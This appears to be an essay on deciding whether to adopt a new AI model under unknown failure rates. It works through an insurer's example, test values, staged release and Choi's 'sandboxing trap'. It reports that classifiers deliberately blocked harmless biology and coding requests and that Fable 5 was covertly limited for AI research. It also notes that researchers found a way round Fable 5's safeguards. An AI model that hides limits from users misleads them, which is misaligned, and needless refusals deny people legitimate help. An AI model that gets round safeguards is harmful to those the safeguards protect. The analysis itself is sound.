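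In Pourbabaee's two-period example, the safe project returns 1, and the new one returns 2 if it is good and 0 if it is not, plus shocks that average either −0.5 or +0.5. In the last period, learning has no further use, so a cautious person, who assumes the −0.5 average, chooses the new project only if 2 × (chance that it is good) − 0.5 is greater than 1, which requires a chance above 75%. If the shocks were known to average zero, any chance above 50% would be enough.

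An expert who supplies reliable information about the new project raises the threshold further. Pourbabaee proves this without assuming that the expert brings bad news. A likely reason is that people who can learn from an expert have less need to learn by trying. So a board that commissions an audit of Model C and then postpones its trial has not necessarily become more afraid of the model. In Pourbabaee's model, the expert is worth most to someone who already leans towards the new project but lacks strong evidence for it.

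Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Anderson (2012) asked people to choose repeatedly between options whose average payoffs they could learn only by trying them. He measured each option's Gittins index, which is roughly the fixed payment a person would accept instead of the option, counting the value of what they would learn from it. The indexes were lower than optimal, so people seemed to undervalue experimenting. But the same people offered more than the optimal amount to be told an option's true average. Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, found that people's attitudes to ambiguity, but not to risk, predicted how they behaved in a game where they could explore new choices or exploit familiar ones.

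Anderson's results suggest that a board which refuses to try Model C might still pay generously for a test of it.

### The value of a perfect test

If a test could reveal p before the insurer chooses, the insurer would take C when p is 1% (a value of 95) or 5% (a value of 75), and W when p is 15% (a value of 50).

To an expected-value maximiser, this is worth

0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 50 = 84.5.

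Without the test, the insurer would choose C, which is worth 82, so the test is worth 2.5. It is worth so little because it changes the decision only one time in ten, and saves only 25 when it does.

An insurer that follows the smooth rule with a = 0.1 would take W without the test, worth 50. With the test, its score is

−(0.6 × e^(−9.5) + 0.3 × e^(−7.5) + 0.1 × e^(−5)) = −0.000885,

which is the score of a known value of −ln(0.000885)/0.1, or about 70. The test is therefore worth about 20, eight times as much as to the expected-value maximiser. Besides improving the decision, it removes the low value of 25 that made C unattractive.

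Under maxmin, the test is worth nothing to the insurer. W already guarantees it 50, and its lowest value with the test is still 50, because p might turn out to be 15%.

| Rule | Best value without the test | Value with the test | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 82 (C) | 84.5 | 2.5 |
| Smooth, a = 0.05 | 64 (C) | 78 | 14 |
| Smooth, a = 0.1 | 50 (W) | 70 | 20 |
| Smooth, a = 0.2 | 50 (W) | 61 | 11 |
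| Smooth, a = 1 | 50 (W) | 52 | 2 |
| Maxmin | 50 (W) | 50 | 0 |

Moderate ambiguity aversion raises the value of a test, but extreme aversion reduces it. The test's value peaks near a = 0.09, where the insurer is indifferent between the models. An insurer that minimises its largest regret would pay up to 25 for the test, because the test removes the regret of choosing C when p is 15%.

Odd-looking results like maxmin's are not unusual in theories of this kind. *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns* (Epstein and Ji, 2017) models a person who can postpone a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn and pay a constant fee per unit of time for noisy signals about its contents. It shows that an ambiguity-averse person can be right, by their own standards, to reject the chance to learn even when the fee is small. Under maxmin, a fee of 1 would lower the insurer's guarantee to 49. But this insurer has no reason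 to turn down a free test, unlike the bettor who would pay not to hear about the ball.

If a firm's managers will choose W unless a test clears C, the test raises the average result from 50 to 84.5. Owners who care about averages and cannot change the managers' rule should therefore be willing to pay up to 34.5 for the test, even though the managers consider it worthless.

### Imperfect tests and rare failures

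No real test reveals p. Suppose an audit flags Model C 80% of the time if p is 15%, and 10% of the time if p is 1% or 5%. After a flag, the weight on 15% rises from 10% to 47%, but C is still worth 58.5 on average, more than W. The expected-value maximiser would choose C whatever the audit found, so the audit is worth nothing to them.

With a = 0.1, the insurer would take C after a clean audit and W after a flag, and it should pay about 16 for the audit. A board that orders an audit should therefore decide beforehand which result would change its choice. Under maxmin, even a clean audit would not change the choice if the board keeps 15% in its set of priors, because a bad model passes the audit one time in five.

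Trying the model on past or invented claims gives more direct evidence, but detecting rare failures takes many trials. If the insurer handles 50,000 claims a year and the fault that causes the loss occurs at random, a yearly chance of 15% means about one such fault in 308,000 claims, and 1% means about one in 5 million. To rule out a p of 10% or more by the 5% test, the insurer would need about 1.4 million trial claims without a loss.

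If running and checking a trial claim costs a penny, that comes to £14,000, or 14 in the units of the example. This is less than the insurer with a = 0.1 would pay for a perfect test, but far more than the 2.5 a year that an expected-value maximiser would gain. A model worth buying could also fail the trials. A model with a p of 1% would cause at least one loss during them about a quarter of the time, and one with a p of 5%, which is still well worth buying, would do so about three quarters of the time. The insurer could allow a few losses and run more trials, but that would cost more.

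Sharing the cost makes more sense. All copies of Model C have the same faults, so one set of trials serves every buyer with similar claims. If 29 insurers split the £14,000, each would pay about £500. Testers can also search for faults deliberately rather than wait for them to turn up at random. This takes fewer trials but doesn't provide an estimate of p.

### Options between the two models

An insurer usually has options between relying entirely on C and relying entirely on W. It can give C only a share of the claims, limit C's permissions, or use C for most claims and W for those where C seems most likely to fail.

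The table compares these options. In the second row, each model carries half the benefit and half the possible loss. The third row uses the clerk who costs 10 a year and limits the loss to 200. In the last two rows, the insurer sends 5% of claims to W. Those claims carry 80% of each model's risk if the insurer chooses them well, but 5% if it chooses them at random.

| Option | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 15% | Average |
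|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for all claims | 95 | 75 | 25 | 82 |
| C for half, W for half | 72.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 66 |
| C with a clerk | 88 | 80 | 60 | 82.8 |
| C with a well-aimed fallback | 89 | 85 | 75 | 86.4 |
| C with a blind fallback | 92.8 | 73.8 | 26.3 | 80.4 |
| W for all claims | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

C with a clerk and C with a well-aimed fallback are each better than W at every value of p. An insurer that can have either should not choose W, however averse it is to ambiguity. Both options are also safer than C alone and slightly better on average. These results depend on the clerk staying alert and on someone being able to tell where C will fail. With an opaque model, the second condition is harder to meet than the first, and a blind fallback is hardly safer than C alone.

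Limiting the number of claims C handles works less well than limiting the size of the damage. A pilot that gives C a tenth of the claims cuts a yearly loss chance of 15% to about 1.6%, but it reduces the evidence in the same proportion, so a year without a loss provides almost no evidence about p. The clerk's limit lets C handle every claim, so evidence builds up as fast as it would without the limit, while the worst loss falls by 60%. The clerk can also record how often C proposes a payment that would have caused the loss, and counting these near misses gives an estimate of p much sooner than counting losses.

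### A staged release in practice

Developers face a similar choice when they decide who may use a new model, and Anthropic combined several of these options in its 2026 releases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company decided in April not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first.

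Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching them. Tests of the model alone could not have revealed this shift, which became visible only at this stage. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, provided they met its security requirements.

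But a release to vetted partners reveals little about misuse, since the partners have no wish to misuse the model. Anthropic planned to learn about misuse separately, by trying new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. This is a sensible way to find out how often the safeguards block harmless requests, but it is weaker evidence of how well they will work on a stronger model, where attackers have more reason to get around them.

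On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It gave the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to vetted partners under the name Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they detect such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The developer can target the fallback reasonably well because the danger comes from what users ask for, and those subjects can be listed in advance. The fallback would not help an insurer whose model misreads an ordinary policy, because that request would not trigger the classifiers.

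General release quickly produced new information. Before the launch, an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a narrower way round the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of what followed, reports that the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's tests also showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had not exposed the abilities that made the model dangerous.

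During those 19 days, an insurer that had moved all its claims to Fable 5 would have had no model, whatever its p. Keeping Model W in working order therefore has a value that none of the decision rules in the example include.

Here too, caution meant losing useful answers, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger than in earlier releases, and the new classifier flagged even more harmless coding requests. An expected-value maximiser could choose a wide margin without any ambiguity aversion, because answering a dangerous request can do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. If one dangerous answer does as much harm as 10,000 useful answers do good, the maximiser should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

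Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology request to Fable 5. The alternative, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. By August, a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped people with everyday health and study questions. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use it for their research. The rerouting was a good tradeoff for most users, but its drawbacks fell almost entirely on these biologists.

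Users also need to be told when a model is restricted. Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy a day after the launch when researchers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A hidden limit makes a buyer's own tests misleading, because the buyer thinks it is testing the capable model but is testing something weaker.

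According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the company still offers one model in two versions, and organisations can apply to use the less restricted one for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

A staged release protects people only from harms that somebody can stop or repair after noticing them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, but it could not have taken back working attack code or a pathogen design that the model had already given someone. The insurer can often recover a wrong payment, but it cannot make a leaked medical file private again. So it should limit each stage according to the worst permanent harm that could happen before anyone noticed. It can tolerate more of the mistakes it can correct, which also provide most of the evidence.

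### When a better model should do less

An organisation may limit a capable model without any dislike of ambiguity. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows that a firm which cares only about expected profit can respond to a better AI model by using AI less. The model has five symbols:

- α (alpha) is deployment, meaning how widely the firm uses AI.
- d is its spending on security.
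- θ (theta) is the AI's capability.
- λ (lambda) is how severe the damage from a security breach is.
- μ (mu) is organisational readiness, which makes AI more productive without making breaches worse.

The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first two terms are the benefit of AI minus the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ. Choi assumes that it grows with capability because firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act before building controls to contain them.

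If λθ is above 1, the firm does best to spend d = α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. The expected damage is then α√(λθ), so damage and spending together come to α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting this from the benefit leaves

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2,

which is highest when α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). Choi also requires λ to be less than μ + 1, so that some deployment is always worthwhile. With λ = 4 and μ = 6, both conditions hold for the capabilities below.

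| Capability θ | Deployment if breaches did no harm | Best deployment | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 1/4 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 1/6 | 8 |

As capability (θ) rises from 1 to 4, breaches become less likely, but the firm spends so much on preventing them, and each one does so much damage, that it should cut deployment from 4 to 3. Beyond θ = λ, the productivity gains outweigh these costs and deployment recovers. A firm that already has a model with θ = 1 should therefore refuse any upgrade that leaves it below θ = 9. Choi calls this the *sandboxing trap*, and it arises even without ambiguity aversion or switching costs.

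Better controls change the result. If the firm reduces λ to 1, its best deployment at the three levels of capability becomes 6, 7 and 10, so it uses more AI as capability rises. Its use of AI also rises with capability if it can install a more capable model without widening the model's access. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that access grows with capability. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but accepts that no existing data show whether more capable systems get more privileges. Choi also sets λ from the average cost of data breaches in four industries. In this illustration, which does not estimate how real firms behave, retail and industrial firms accept one upgrade that financial and healthcare firms refuse.

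### Harm to outsiders

The analysis so far has assumed that the firm bears all the losses. But when an insurer's model leaks a medical file or wrongly refuses a claim, much of the harm falls on other people. Choi assumes that outsiders lose e for every 1 the firm loses, so counting everyone's losses means replacing λ with (1 + e)λ. With λ = 4, μ = 6, θ = 4 and e = 0.5, the best deployment for society is about 1.2, while the firm chooses 3. If a regulator can restrict deployment but cannot make the firm spend more on security, the best limit falls to 1. A firm can therefore use less AI than it would if there were no breaches and still use more than is best for society.

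Harm to outsiders has less effect on the choice between W and C in the original example. Suppose the loss of 500 comes with a further harm of h to claimants, whichever model causes it. On the original weights, C is still better in total until h reaches 2,000, because its average failure rate is only 1.6 percentage points higher than W's. But if p is 15%, the gap is 13 points, and claimants could be much worse off because their insurer chose on averages. They have not agreed to that gamble and get little of the gain. Their exposure is a better reason for caution than the directors' own dislike of unknown odds. A promise to compensate claimants fully would remove much of this concern, at least for harms that money can repair.

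Caution can also leave outsiders worse off. If Model C settles claims faster and more accurately, the insurer's customers lose part of the 32 when the board picks W. Biologists and their future patients bore some of the burden of Fable 5's safety margin. A board that chooses W on behalf of claimants should ask whether claimants would want that choice, since they may prefer a quick payment to protection from a small chance of a serious error.

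### When rivals adopt the capable model

Competition matters only if it affects the two choices differently. If rivals use Model C to cut prices, and the insurer must match them whichever model it has, both models lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. But if the insurer would lose customers with W and keep them with C, W's benefit might fall from 60 to 30. W would then be worth 20, while C would be worth 25 even if p is 15%, so the insurer should switch to C under maxmin too. Choi notes that competition could push firms into adopting advanced AI that would otherwise lower their value, which could increase total exposure to cyberattack.

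An insurer that waits can also learn from its rivals' experience with C while they bear the losses. *Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) describes an experiment in which two players could each try an uncertain option and learn from both players' results. Players undervalued information, but they also behaved strategically. When only one of them tried the option in the first round, theory correctly predicted which one at least 96% of the time. Waiting works for a single insurer as long as another goes first and reports the results. If every insurer waits, none of them learns anything, and those that do try C have little reason to publish their failures.

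If most rivals adopt C, W becomes more valuable when C fails, as the team of human adjusters did in the discussion of regret. This gives the insurer a reason to keep W that does not depend on ambiguity aversion.

Withholding a model also does less good as competitors catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Withholding such a model therefore gives defenders a limited time to repair their software, and the benefit depends on how many of the flaws they fix in that time.
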